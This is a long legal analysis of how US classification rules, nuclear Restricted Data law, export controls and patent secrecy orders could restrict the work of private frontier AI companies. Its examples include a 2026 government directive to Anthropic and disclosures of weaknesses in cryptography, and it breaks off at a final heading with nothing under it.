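# Classification and secrecy orders for privately developed AI: legal powers, patents, and effects on companies and research

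## What AI companies keep secret, and how a government can make it secret by law

Most of the law on official secrecy concerns information that a government made or holds, such as war plans, intelligence sources and codes. A smaller body of law lets a government restrict technical knowledge that a private company or a university produced. In the United States, that law developed around nuclear physics, patents and the arms trade. It is relevant to artificial intelligence because private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An official who wants part of that work kept secret has to persuade the owner or find a legal power that covers property the government does not own.

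### What a frontier AI company holds

Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that make up the finished system. Anyone who copies the files containing the weights can run the model without paying to train it. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a commentary on unreleased models, gives an estimated cost approaching $1 billion for a frontier training run. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models secret and sell only the use of those models. Other developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

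A company also holds algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or a model more capable. They are harder to guard than weights in one respect, because a good training method may fit in a message between two colleagues, while stealing weights means moving a very large amount of data out of a protected network. In 2023, according to AI Frontiers, a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government broke into OpenAI's internal communications and obtained information about how its researchers design models.

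Companies also keep secret their findings about what a model can do. A major model typically spends months inside the company before release, and during that time only the staff and the people they choose to tell know its abilities. Some findings concern the outside world more than the model. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed in a joint statement that their researchers, testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government and withheld their methods. A few months earlier, Anthropic had published similar results in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which describes an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, which is probably much of the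 reason Anthropic published this work but withheld the later methods.

Staff know-how is a company's least tangible holding. Engineers remember which approaches failed, how to rescue a failing training run, and which published results to ignore. A company cannot encrypt this knowledge or lock it in a data centre, and engineers take it with them when they change employers. Trade-secret law can stop a former employee from using a particular confidential method, but not from using their general skills. California, where several of the leading companies have their headquarters, also refuses to enforce most agreements that bar staff from joining a competitor.

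### The patent bargain and the trade secret

An inventor who wants legal protection for a new method can seek a patent. The inventor must describe the invention fully enough for a skilled person to reproduce it, and in return the state grants a temporary monopoly, usually lasting until twenty years after the filing date. Until the patent expires, its owner can stop others from using the invention, even if they thought of it independently. Afterwards, anyone may use it. The US patent office ordinarily publishes an application eighteen months after filing, often before the inventor knows whether the patent will be granted.

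A trade secret is valuable business information that the law protects only while its owner keeps it secret. Unlike a patent, it requires no registration or disclosure, and its protection has no fixed end. But the protection is weaker than a patent's, because the owner can sue someone who steals the information or breaks a promise of confidence, but not a rival who works out the same thing alone.

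Trade secrecy suits most of what a frontier company holds better than patents do. Weights fit the patent system poorly because a patent protects a way of making or doing something, and weights are only the product of such a process. A training method might qualify, although American courts refuse patents on abstract ideas and on mathematics as such, which leaves many software patents open to challenge. A patent on a training method would also disclose it to every competitor and be hard to enforce, since the company could rarely tell whether a competitor was using the method inside a closed data centre.

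AI companies still patent and publish some of their work. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a public paper in 2017, and Google also patented it. Publishing attracts researchers and lets others check and build on a result, but it ends any trade secret in whatever the paper reveals.

This commercial choice affects how much the government sees. The patent-secrecy statute, printed in the U.S. Code as *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, applies when publishing an application or granting a patent would disclose an invention. If a company never files an application, the patent office has no publication or patent to block. The secrecy power designed expressly for private inventions therefore doesn't reach the companies that are already the most secretive.

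### Why officials want secrecy

Officials give three reasons for restricting technical knowledge: rival states might steal it, dangerous people might misuse it, and their own government may want to keep the advantage it brings.

Preventing theft is the reason for secrecy on which companies and governments agree most readily. President Trump made it US policy to protect American intellectual property from "exploitation and theft by adversaries" in the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Three days later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to help willing companies secure their most advanced AI. The memorandum singles out malicious distillation, in which an outsider trains a new model on the answers of someone else's model. Securing a model's weights does not prevent distillation, because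 it requires only access to the model's answers.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Determining if Information is RD, FRD, or TFNI* requires an Energy Department official deciding whether to make nuclear information secret to consider whether it would help terrorists build a nuclear weapon. The comparable fear for AI is that someone will use prompts to get around a model's safeguards. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company understood the reason to be that the government believed it had learned of a bypass method.

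The White House memorandum on national security promises a "decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". This aim can conflict with the other two. An intelligence agency that learns of a flaw in a widely used cipher can use it to read other people's messages only until they repair it, but the public is safer the sooner everyone repairs it. An official who cites "national security" for keeping such a flaw secret may mean protection from attackers or the freedom to attack, and an outsider can't tell which from the phrase alone.

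The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which governs classified information, forbids officials from classifying anything to hide lawbreaking, spare an organisation embarrassment or restrain competition. The nuclear rules contain the same prohibitions.

### Six routes to a restriction

Classified information is information that an authorised official has marked Confidential, Secret or Top Secret under the president's order. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do, and the information must fall within one of eight subject areas, including cryptology and scientific matters related to national security. Restricted Data is a separate category for information about nuclear weapons and nuclear materials. US law treats this information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. A secrecy order blocks a patent and forbids disclosure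 of the invention.

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods and technology to foreigners. They also cover "deemed exports", the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country. The government did not publish its June 2026 order to Anthropic or name the legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the most likely legal basis as the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which the Commerce Department can privately tell a company that it needs a licence.

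A government can also get what it wants from companies by contract or by request. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the administration had asked AI companies to pause some code-breaking research. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, has disputed reports that it made such a request, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

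| Route | Source of authority | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Does it cover work the government neither paid for nor owns? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Presidential order, currently the White House's Executive Order 13526 | An authorised official finds that disclosure could damage national security | Officials, and the government's contractors, licensees and grantees | Ordinarily no, unless the information is under government control |
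| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act of 1954 | The information concerns nuclear weapons, nuclear materials or their use for energy, and its release would pose an undue risk | Anyone who holds it | Yes |
| Secrecy order | Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 | Someone applies for a patent, and a defence agency judges that disclosure would harm national security | The applicant, later owners, and others with a legal tie to them | Yes |
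| Export controls | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | The Commerce Department issues a rule, or writes privately to a company | Anyone exporting the technology or releasing it to foreign nationals | Yes |
| Contract terms | The agreement itself | A company signs a contract or accepts a grant | The parties, and subcontractors if the terms extend to them | Yes, as far as the company agrees |
| Informal request | None is needed | An official asks | Nobody, in law | Yes, if the company cooperates |

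Classification is the best known of these powers, but it is the least suited to a private laboratory. Under the White House order, an official may classify only information that the US government owns, produced, had produced for it, or controls. The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, says in *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* that the system aims to keep unauthorised people from "government-held information". A training method that a company developed with its own money and has shown to no agency does not obviously fit either description.

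The power to classify nuclear information has no such limit, but its subject is narrow. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Energy Department may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can make that decision, and it must be in writing. The department must then publish a notice, but the notice need not reveal any details. Under the same rules, basic science, including mathematics, is presumed unclassified. The power would most plausibly apply to an AI company if its model began producing usable nuclear weapon designs. It does not cover advances in training methods, however important, because they are not nuclear information.

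Export controls can apply to people inside the United States. The June 2026 directive covered foreign nationals in the country, including those employed by Anthropic, and Anthropic responded by temporarily disabling the two models for every customer. Just Security noted that the Commerce Department had used private letters fairly regularly, particularly over semiconductor sales to China, but called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

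A company that signs a government contract agrees to follow some of the rules of the classification system. Under the White House order, a contractor's engineer who has no authority to classify information, but produces some that the engineer believes should be classified, must protect it and send it promptly to the responsible agency. The agency then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Contracts also give officials leverage. The White House memorandum directs agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, such as the policy that no supplier should be able to switch off an AI system on which the armed forces depend. That provision concerns control more than secrecy, but a company with large government contracts has more to lose by refusing an informal request than a company with none.

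### Government access and government secrecy

In public debate, people often confuse government access, which lets the state learn what a company knows, with government secrecy, which bars others from learning it. Either can occur without the other.

The voluntary scheme in White House order 14409 gives the government access to AI models without imposing secrecy on their developers. A developer may give the government a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order calls for confidentiality and intellectual-property protections for what the developer shares, and it states that it does not authorize a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model. Access can also be compulsory. According to *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*, by the law firm Linklaters, a 2023 order by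 President Biden imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers until Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The directive to Anthropic restricted who could use two models, which did not require the government to learn anything about the weights or how Anthropic had trained them. A patent secrecy order, by contrast, involves both government access to the information and secrecy, because defence agencies read the application before deciding whether to suppress it.

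In practice, officials tend to get access to information before classifying it, because they can hardly describe the damage a disclosure would do without knowing what would be disclosed. Access also creates new information that the government can classify. If an agency tests a private model, it can classify the results under the ordinary rules because it produced them, even when it cannot classify the model itself. The White House order requires a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities, with officials sharing the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so the government could know something about a company's model that the company is not allowed to see.

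Government access also creates a security risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that companies joining the voluntary scheme may face more probing questions about model architecture, training data and adversarial test results. It adds that collecting such possibly sensitive details in federal systems could make those systems a target for the thieves the policy is meant to keep out.

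## Deciding whether privately made AI work can be classified

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, still governs ordinary classification. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the system, cited it as the governing text in an August 2026 notice, *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions*. Before classifying anything under the order, an official needs four things: the authority to classify, a government tie to the information, a subject on the order's list, and damage that the official can identify or describe. A frontier AI company's work will often concern a listed subject, and an official can usually describe some damage, but most attempts to classify the work would fail because it lacks a tie to the government.

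### The tests in the order

Few people have the authority to classify information. It belongs to the president, the vice president, agency heads and other officials whom the president designates, and those to whom they delegate it in writing. They must receive training every year, partly in how to avoid classifying too much, or lose the authority until they do. An engineer who tests AI models for an agency probably lacks this authority and would have to pass an alarming result to someone who can classify it.

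The government can classify information only if it owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it. Control is less clear than ownership and production, which are fairly plain, and the White House order doesn't define it. The implementing rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart I—Reporting and Definitions*, define control as the authority of the agency that originated the information, or of its successor, to regulate access to it. On a literal reading, no agency can control a training method that a company invented, because no agency originated it. An official could argue that an agency also controls information if an agreement lets it restrict access. The Department of Defense's manual on classified information, *DoDM 5200.01-V1* (2012), gives that argument some support because it lets a developer place research under the classification system while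 keeping ownership.

Three of the eight listed subjects plainly matter for AI: cryptology, scientific and technological matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems and infrastructure. The order does bar officials from classifying "basic scientific research information not clearly related to the national security". But this protects only research that is both basic and without a clear security connection. A theorem about why neural networks learn would probably qualify. A faster attack on a cipher probably would not, however abstract the mathematics. (NSDD-189, a 1985 presidential directive on university research, has a separate role.)

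An official may also classify a collection of unclassified facts if combining them reveals something new that meets the other tests. AI models are good at combining scattered facts, but the government still needs a connection to the collection before it can classify it.

The level of secrecy depends on the expected harm: "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2001.10*, the official need not write down the damage when deciding to classify, but must be able to justify the decision in writing if someone asks. An official with significant doubt about the need for secrecy must not classify, but the order gives nobody a right to enforce this rule in court.

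### What the 1978 order said about private research

An earlier order, President Carter's *Executive Order 12065* (1978), barred officials from classifying the product of non-government research unless the government first acquired a proprietary interest in it. This protection did not cover products that incorporated or revealed classified information the developer had previously been given access to. The order did not affect patent secrecy.

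President Reagan replaced Carter's order four years later. The National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reprints Reagan's order, which keeps the protection for basic research but drops the sentence on non-government research from the list of limits. It also adds cryptology to the list of subjects that can be classified. Obama's order did not restore the sentence. I doubt this omission proves that presidents since 1982 have wanted the power to classify private research, because the current order still requires a tie to the government, and agencies have kept versions of Carter's rule in their own instructions.

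The Department of Defense manual, revised in January 2025, contains the clearest of these instructions. It covers research that a contractor or an individual does independently, without access to related classified information. Officials may classify the results only if the government first acquires a proprietary interest or if the developer asks them to. If the developer refuses to go through security clearance and the government acquires no interest, officials may not classify the work. The manual then suggests considering other controls, such as export controls.

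A stricter version applies to companies that already handle government secrets. Under *§ 117.13 Classification* of the Code of Federal Regulations, information that a contractor originates outside a classified contract can be classified only if it meets two conditions. It must incorporate classified information that the contractor had already seen, and the government must wholly or partly own it, have produced it or had it produced, or control it.

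These two texts conflict if, for example, the Pentagon buys the rights to a training method developed without classified information. The Pentagon's manual would let it classify the method, but the rule for contractors, read literally, would not. The president's order outranks both and requires only the tie to the government, so the Pentagon would probably prevail, though the company's lawyers would have an argument against classification.

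A future president could remove the ownership test as easily as Reagan removed Carter's sentence. Even then, an executive order mainly directs the executive branch. The current order provides sanctions for officials, contractors, licensees, certificate holders and grantees, but not for a company with no such connection to the government. A president would ordinarily need a statute to bind everyone else.

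### Four pieces of AI work

The table applies the tests to four kinds of work that a frontier company might have.

| Work | Tie to the government | Likely answer | What lawyers could dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training method the company paid for itself | None | Officials cannot classify it | Whether staff drew on classified information they had seen elsewhere |
| A model fine-tuned on classified data under contract | The company produced it for the government | Officials can classify the tuned model, but not the original | Whether the weights contain the classified data |
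| The result of a classified government test of a private model | The government produced it | Officials can classify the result, but not the model | Whether holding a copy of the model amounts to control |
| A code-breaking result the company reports voluntarily | None, unless the company agrees to one | Officials cannot classify the result, but can classify their own analysis of it | Whether reporting it gives the government control |

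The training method is the easiest case as long as the company keeps its commercial and classified work apart. The Defense manual protects only research done without access to related classified information. If the same engineers work on a secret project and the company's next model, the company may struggle to show that an idea came from the commercial work. Separate teams cost money and slow the exchange of ideas, but they preserve the company's claim to its own methods.

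Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new material. When a contractor does this with classified data, no senior official needs to make a new classification decision. Contractor staff must themselves mark anything that restates classified information or generates it "in new form", following the guidance that comes with the contract. Users can sometimes get a model to reproduce its training data, so a cautious security officer would treat the tuned weights as classified, even though they are not a restatement that anyone could read directly. The original model existed before the contract and contains none of the classified data. When the contract ends, the company must hand over government material and anything else it owes the government, but it may ordinarily keep copies of government material for two years.

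Government tests raise a different difficulty, because an agency may classify what it finds. The voluntary scheme of June 2026 allows agencies up to 30 days with a model, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The company still owns the model, and lending a copy does not make the agency its originator. But if the agency briefs a cleared employee on a classified finding, that employee cannot repeat it to uncleared colleagues, who may be the only people able to fix the problem. If those colleagues discover the same flaw independently, their discovery is the company's own information. The company therefore has good reason to test thoroughly, and to date its records, before it hands the model over.

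The code-breaking case resembles what Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026, when they told the government about weaknesses in widely used cryptography. Cryptology is a listed subject, and the possible damage is easy to describe. An official might argue that the government gained control of the information when it received the report, but the wording of a NASA rule implies that showing information to an agency does not by itself bring it under the government's authority. Under *§ 1203.405* of the Code of Federal Regulations, NASA may examine proprietary information that a company shows it. If NASA does not support the company's proposal but thinks the information would merit classification "if it were under Government jurisdiction", it should ordinarily explain to the company why safeguards would be appropriate. The rule binds only NASA, but it is good evidence of how agencies have understood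 the limit.

A company that is also a defence contractor has less freedom, because it must protect and submit anything it believes should be classified, even work outside any classified contract. The agency might well conclude that it has no power to classify the result, but the company could not publish until then.

### Challenging a classification decision

The order encourages "authorized holders" to challenge classifications they think are improper, and forbids retaliation against them. An authorized holder must be eligible for access to classified information, have signed a nondisclosure agreement and need the information for government work. A researcher without a clearance therefore cannot use this process to challenge an official's decision to classify the researcher's own discovery.

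A contractor first asks the agency that issued the contract for a remedy, then makes a formal written challenge. If it has no written answer within 60 days, it asks the agency supervising its security for help. After 120 days without a response, it may appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel. Throughout the process, the contractor must protect the information at its current or proposed classification level, whichever is higher.

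The National Security Advisor and the director of national intelligence's office each have a representative on the panel, as do the National Archives and three departments (Justice, Defense and State). The panel can overrule an agency, though the agency can appeal to the president. But ISOO reported in August 2026 that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting, over half of them because agencies had missed their deadlines. The right to appeal to the panel is therefore of little use to an AI company, whose methods may be out of date within a year.

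### Restricted Data

A different law, the Atomic Energy Act, covers nuclear information. It defines Restricted Data as all data concerning the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (broadly, plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Restricted Data excludes data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

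This definition does not mention ownership or require an official to act first, so information that meets it is called "born classified" or "born secret". According to Quist's history of the system, *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, Congress chose this approach in 1946, after an early draft of the law had tried to leave basic science free and restrict only the related technology. Legislators found the boundary too hard to draw, so they controlled nearly everything.

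Quist points out that a person without a clearance can lawfully generate Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it. The Act prohibits communicating the information to unauthorised people but does not prohibit thinking of it.

The Energy Department's regulations are milder than the Act and do not fully match it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Subpart A—Introduction*, officials presume that new information within the definition is classified until the department's Director of Classification decides. The director weighs, among other things, whether knowledgeable people already know the information and whether publication would benefit the public, and may not classify it if there is significant doubt. For private information, the Secretary or Deputy Secretary must sign a written decision, and the information's status before then is unclear. On Quist's reading of the Act, it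 is already Restricted Data, and officials can only declassify it. A company relying on the regulations could reply that it has no secret to protect until it receives the decision. It would be safer for the company to ask the department before telling anyone else.

Few decisions on whether privately generated information can be classified are public. On June 26, 2001, the Secretary of Energy determined that some privately generated information about SILEX, an Australian company's process for separating uranium isotopes with lasers, was Restricted Data. This kind of enrichment can produce fuel for a power station or material for a bomb. Quist calls the determination the first use of the department's 1998 regulation on private information.

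SILEX was not the only case, although Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, described it as unique before publishing a correction. Andrew Weston-Dawkes, who directed the department's classification office, recalled at least one other case, involving a technology like AVLIS, which separates isotopes by shining lasers on vaporised metal. Bryan Siebert, a former director, remembered that officials had also considered some of the laser-fusion work of a private company, KMS Fusion, to be classified in the early 1970s. These recollections give few details, so the true number of cases is uncertain.

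Officials have also obtained secrecy without a formal decision. In the 1960s, according to Quist, the Atomic Energy Commission asked four companies to stop their private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium, and they complied. In 1972 the commission told anyone working on isotope separation to notify it once they had demonstrated a process. All these cases concerned a narrow set of nuclear technologies that officials already understood and were watching. General-purpose AI models are harder to watch because their developers may not know what nuclear information a model can produce until someone asks it.

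### When a model produces nuclear weapons information

Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to AI. If a model explains how to build a nuclear bomb, its developer may be communicating Restricted Data, even if the model assembled the answer from public sources. They rely on the 1979 *Progressive* case, in which a court temporarily stopped a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb. Their claim of "a high chance" that a court would find a violation seems too confident, because the government dropped the case before any final ruling and the criminal offence depends on what the discloser intended or had reason to believe.

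They also distinguish between models whose weights anyone can download and models that a company keeps on its own computers. If the public can retrieve nuclear secrets from open weights, the weights themselves might be born secret. If a company can filter a closed model's answers, perhaps only the answers are. This distinction is sensible for deciding who has communicated a secret, but less convincing as an account of what the weights contain, because a filter keeps users from the information without removing it from the model. If closed weights did count as Restricted Data, the company's uncleared engineers could not lawfully work with them, and the company would have trouble operating. Officials who want the company's cooperation therefore have a strong reason to avoid that conclusion.

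Developers' own safety warnings could count against them. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company that has publicly warned of nuclear risks might find it hard to deny having had "reason to believe" that its model could cause harm. A company that tested and published less would look more innocent, which gives developers an incentive to do less of both.

The Act does not reserve the testing of AI models for nuclear weapons knowledge to the government, and a company may question its own model. Judging the answers is harder, because the people who know whether a plausible weapon design is correct hold clearances and mostly work for the Energy Department, its laboratories or the armed forces. An uncleared tester who obtains a correct design may have generated Restricted Data without being able to tell. Zhang and Henderson add that the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission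 can subpoena a developer to examine a suspect model's outputs.

Anthropic dealt with this by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the nuclear stockpile. Government specialists began testing its Claude models in a classified setting in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had worked with the agency and the national laboratories to build a filter that separates worrying nuclear conversations from harmless ones, with 96% accuracy in preliminary tests. Since most people who ask about nuclear physics are students or just curious, even a small error rate could produce more false alarms than real ones. The arrangement still let the government contribute its knowledge without teaching the company's engineers how to design weapons.

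Federal control of nuclear information may also limit what states can do. SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have made developers liable for mass casualties from weapons that their models helped create, including nuclear ones. Zhang and Henderson warn that the Atomic Energy Act might pre-empt, or override, the nuclear part of such a law, because Congress included no clause preserving state powers over nuclear information. This risk is limited, however. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court held that federal regulation of nuclear safety did not bar punitive damages under state law against a nuclear company, and liability under a state AI law might survive on similar grounds. The pre-emption argument also does not apply to state rules on biological and chemical weapons.

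### Criminal penalties for disclosure

Violating the classification order is not in itself a crime. An official or contractor who violates it may lose a job or a clearance, but prosecutors can bring charges only under a statute. The main statutes apply to different people.

| Law | Whom it binds | What it punishes | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2274(a) | Anyone with Restricted Data | Disclosing it with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | Life imprisonment |
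| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2274(b) | Anyone with Restricted Data | Disclosing it with reason to believe it will be used for either purpose | Ten years |
| Atomic Energy Act, 42 U.S.C. 2277 | Current and former officials, contractors, licensees and their staff | Knowingly disclosing Restricted Data to an unauthorised person | A fine of $12,500 |
| Espionage Act, 18 U.S.C. 793 | Anyone, though some parts depend on how the person got the information | Mishandling or disclosing national defence information | Ten years |
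| Cryptographic information, 18 U.S.C. 798 | Anyone | Knowingly and wilfully disclosing or publishing classified information about codes or communications intelligence | Ten years |

Under the Atomic Energy Act, the attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens. The Espionage Act can apply to information that has no classification marking, but courts have generally limited it to information the government itself holds closely, which would exclude most company secrets.

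The cryptography statute is the most troubling for an AI company. It covers codes and ciphers of the United States or any foreign government, and the US government uses many of the same ciphers as everyone else. The statute defines classified information as anything that a US agency has "specifically designated" for limited distribution for reasons of national security, and it does not require the government to own the information. A prosecutor could therefore argue that publishing a company's code-breaking result becomes a crime once an agency designates it. The company would answer that an agency gets its power to designate information from the president's order, which does not extend to private work. The company has the better argument, in part because courts read criminal statutes narrowly when their meaning is in doubt. Prosecutors have used the statute against people who took secrets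 from inside the government, such as Edward Snowden, the former NSA contractor charged in 2013. But a researcher who published would be risking ten years in prison on an untested reading of the law, so an official might be able to deter publication just by mentioning the statute.

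## Placing a secrecy order on a patent application

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers privately funded work that the classification order cannot, but only once someone has filed a patent application on it. Congress had allowed similar secrecy orders during both world wars. The Act made this power permanent when a peace treaty with Japan was about to end the wartime orders still in force, according to Nestor's *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026).

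### From filing to order

The Patent Office screens every application, including provisional ones, the informal first filings that many companies use to secure an early date. According to IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners’ Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025), the examiners' union told a court that 25 of the office's nearly 9,000 examiners do this screening, and that they spend little more than two minutes on each application. They check it against defence agencies' list of sensitive subjects, the Patent Security Category Review List. In two minutes, an examiner can probably notice that an application concerns code-breaking, but might miss that a general training method would also make a model better at cyberattacks.

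If an application looks sensitive, the Patent Office (USPTO) lets the relevant agencies read it, including the Defense and Energy Departments and any other agency the president has designated, such as the Department of Homeland Security. *Secrecy Orders* (2022), a chapter of the USPTO's manual, reprints rules under which these agencies do not see applications on inventions made outside the United States. A method that Google's researchers devised in London would therefore not go through this review, though British law might apply to it.

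The Act treats government-owned and private inventions differently. If the government has a property interest in an invention, the agency concerned need only believe that disclosure "might" harm national security. For a private invention, the Patent Office must first think that disclosure might be harmful, and a defence agency must then conclude that it "would" be. The private standard is stricter on paper, but the Act doesn't define harm to national security or give the applicant a hearing before the order. The Patent Office can't overrule the agency either, because the Act provides that it "shall" issue the order. A Patent Office official told Inventors Digest, "I don't know of any time when we didn't take the recommendation".

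A secrecy order covers the invention itself as well as the application. The company may not reveal the invention in any form to anyone who did not already know of it, including its own employees, unless the order or a later permit allows it. If the company has already told US citizens in the United States about the invention, it must inform them of the order and the penalties. If it has told foreign nationals or people living abroad, it must not mention the order to them and must report their names to the Patent Office. An AI laboratory with an international staff could therefore have to inform one engineer of the order but not mention it to another who helped develop the same method.

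When an application is under a secrecy order, the USPTO deletes the file from its electronic systems and keeps it on paper, according to its *Handling of Applications under Secrecy Order and/or Bearing National Security Markings* (2022). Examiners with security clearances then assess the application in a secure location. If they find the invention patentable, the office tells the applicant and the agency that requested the order, and suspends the application until the order ends.

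### The three types of order

A Type I order covers unclassified, export-controlled technology with a military or space use. It is the least restrictive type, intended to let the applicant use the technical information widely without exporting it unlawfully. The order lists the countries where the applicant may seek a patent.

A Type II secrecy order applies when the information is classified or could be classified and the applicant already has a security agreement with the Defense Department. The applicant must handle the invention as classified material, and may share it with people who have the right clearance and a need to know. A frontier AI company with classified defence contracts would probably receive this type of order for a sensitive invention.

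Type III, the general order, covers everything else, including potentially classifiable inventions whose owners have no security agreement. It forbids disclosure to anyone without written consent from the Commissioner for Patents, although USPTO says the order often comes with a permit that relaxes this rule. A company with no defence work starts with the strictest terms because it has no cleared staff or approved premises.

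### Renewals, appeals and penalties

An order lasts for up to a year, but the agency can renew it as often as it likes by stating that the national interest still requires secrecy. During a declared national emergency, Title 35 of the U.S. Code keeps orders in force until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's 1950 emergency kept orders in force this way until 1979. Presidents have declared many emergencies since then, but a 1976 law requires them to specify which statutory powers they are using, and the Patent Office still renews orders yearly.

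An applicant can ask for a permit to tell particular people about the invention, a modification that allows filing abroad, or an end to the order. An applicant petitioning to end it might show that someone has already published the invention, so secrecy is futile. The Patent Office forwards these petitions to the defence agency that wanted the order, which makes the first decision. If the agency refuses to lift the order, the applicant has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Nestor considers success unlikely because applicants may not know why the agency objected.

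USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) estimates that the office will receive five petitions a year to end secrecy orders and 20 for permits or modifications, while more than 6,500 orders are in force. These low numbers are weak evidence that private applicants are content, because most orders cover inventions by the government or its contractors, who often have little reason to object.

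Applicants can also offer to remove the sensitive passages, as long as what remains still explains how to make and use the invention. This might work for a training method if only one example in the application is sensitive. It would not work for a code-breaking technique, because the agency wants to hide the technique itself. Information that is also classified or Restricted Data stays secret after the order ends.

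Anyone who knows of a secrecy order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission faces up to two years in prison and a fine of $10,000. Under section 182 of the Act, reprinted in *Foreign Filing Licenses* (USPTO, 2022), the USPTO may also declare the invention abandoned. The applicant then loses the chance of a patent and all claims against the United States based on the invention, including for compensation. The fine is trivial for a large AI company, but an individual researcher or executive could go to prison.

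If the order ends, Section 154 of the patent statute extends the patent by a day for each day that the order delayed the grant. If examiners found an invention patentable in the application's third year and the order ended in its tenth, the patent would gain about seven years. The added years come at the end of the patent's life, when few training methods are likely to be worth copying.

### The foreign filing licence

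The Act also requires anyone who makes an invention in the United States to get a foreign filing licence before applying for a patent in another country, unless a US application has been on file for six months without a secrecy order. This gives the government a chance to see the invention before the inventor files abroad.

Most applicants obtain a foreign filing licence without a separate request, because every US patent application counts as a request for one. The filing receipt shows whether the office has granted it. An applicant who needs the licence sooner can petition for it, and the law firm Finnegan says that the office typically grants such petitions within three business days. The USPTO estimates in its notice that people with no corresponding US application will file 6,948 petitions a year, so the licence requirement is the part of the Invention Secrecy Act that companies are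 most likely to encounter.

A company that files abroad without a licence forfeits its right to a US patent on the invention. It can ask for a licence afterwards if it made an honest error and the government would not have wanted to keep the invention secret. A wilful violation carries the same criminal penalties as breaching a secrecy order. The patent office can revoke a licence at any time. An applicant who has waited six months can file abroad without a licence, but a later secrecy order removes that freedom.

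The licence covers technical information sent abroad to obtain a patent. It does not let a company send the same information to a foreign subsidiary that wants to build a product. The company must follow the ordinary export rules for that transfer.

### Two years with and without an order

Suppose an AI company's model finds a faster way to break a widely used cipher, and the company files a US patent application on January 4, 2027. In the first case, no agency objects. In the second, the Patent Office issues a Type III order on March 15, 2027, without a permit, and the agency renews it every year.

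| Time since filing | Without an order | With an order |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (April 4, 2027) | The company may publish the technique. It needs a licence to file abroad. | The company may not tell anyone new, including new staff. It can ask for a permit, for example to warn the people who maintain the cipher. |
| 6 months (July 4, 2027) | The company may file abroad without a licence. | The company may file abroad only with permission, and only in countries that have agreed to keep the application secret. |
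| 12 months (January 4, 2028) | This is the last day to file abroad and keep the January 2027 date. | The same deadline applies. If the company has no permission to file, it loses the early date. |
| 24 months (January 4, 2029) | The Patent Office has probably published the application, at about 18 months. Examination may still be under way. | The office has neither published the application nor granted a patent. The renewed order runs until March 2029. |

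Before March 15, the Act does not stop the company from publishing, even if defence officials are already reading the application. The Patent Office may not publish an application under security review until six months after filing or three months after referral, whichever is later, but this rule does not bind the applicant. To keep a dangerous technique secret, an agency therefore has to act before the company publishes or persuade it to wait.

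Missing the 12-month deadline may harm the company more than the delay in the United States. American law can later extend the US patent, but not the company's foreign rights. If a rival files in Germany during the second year, the company may have no earlier German date to defeat the rival's claim.

The company might also accept these restrictions and never get a patent, because American courts could regard the attack as unpatentable mathematics. The security review comes before the patent office decides whether an invention qualifies for a patent, so the government can keep secret an invention that would never have received one.

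The dates would be the same for a training method, but a company would want dozens of engineers to use a good one, whereas a code-breaking technique may be useful to only a handful of specialists. Under a secrecy order, the company would need permission before teaching the method to a new recruit.

### How many orders exist

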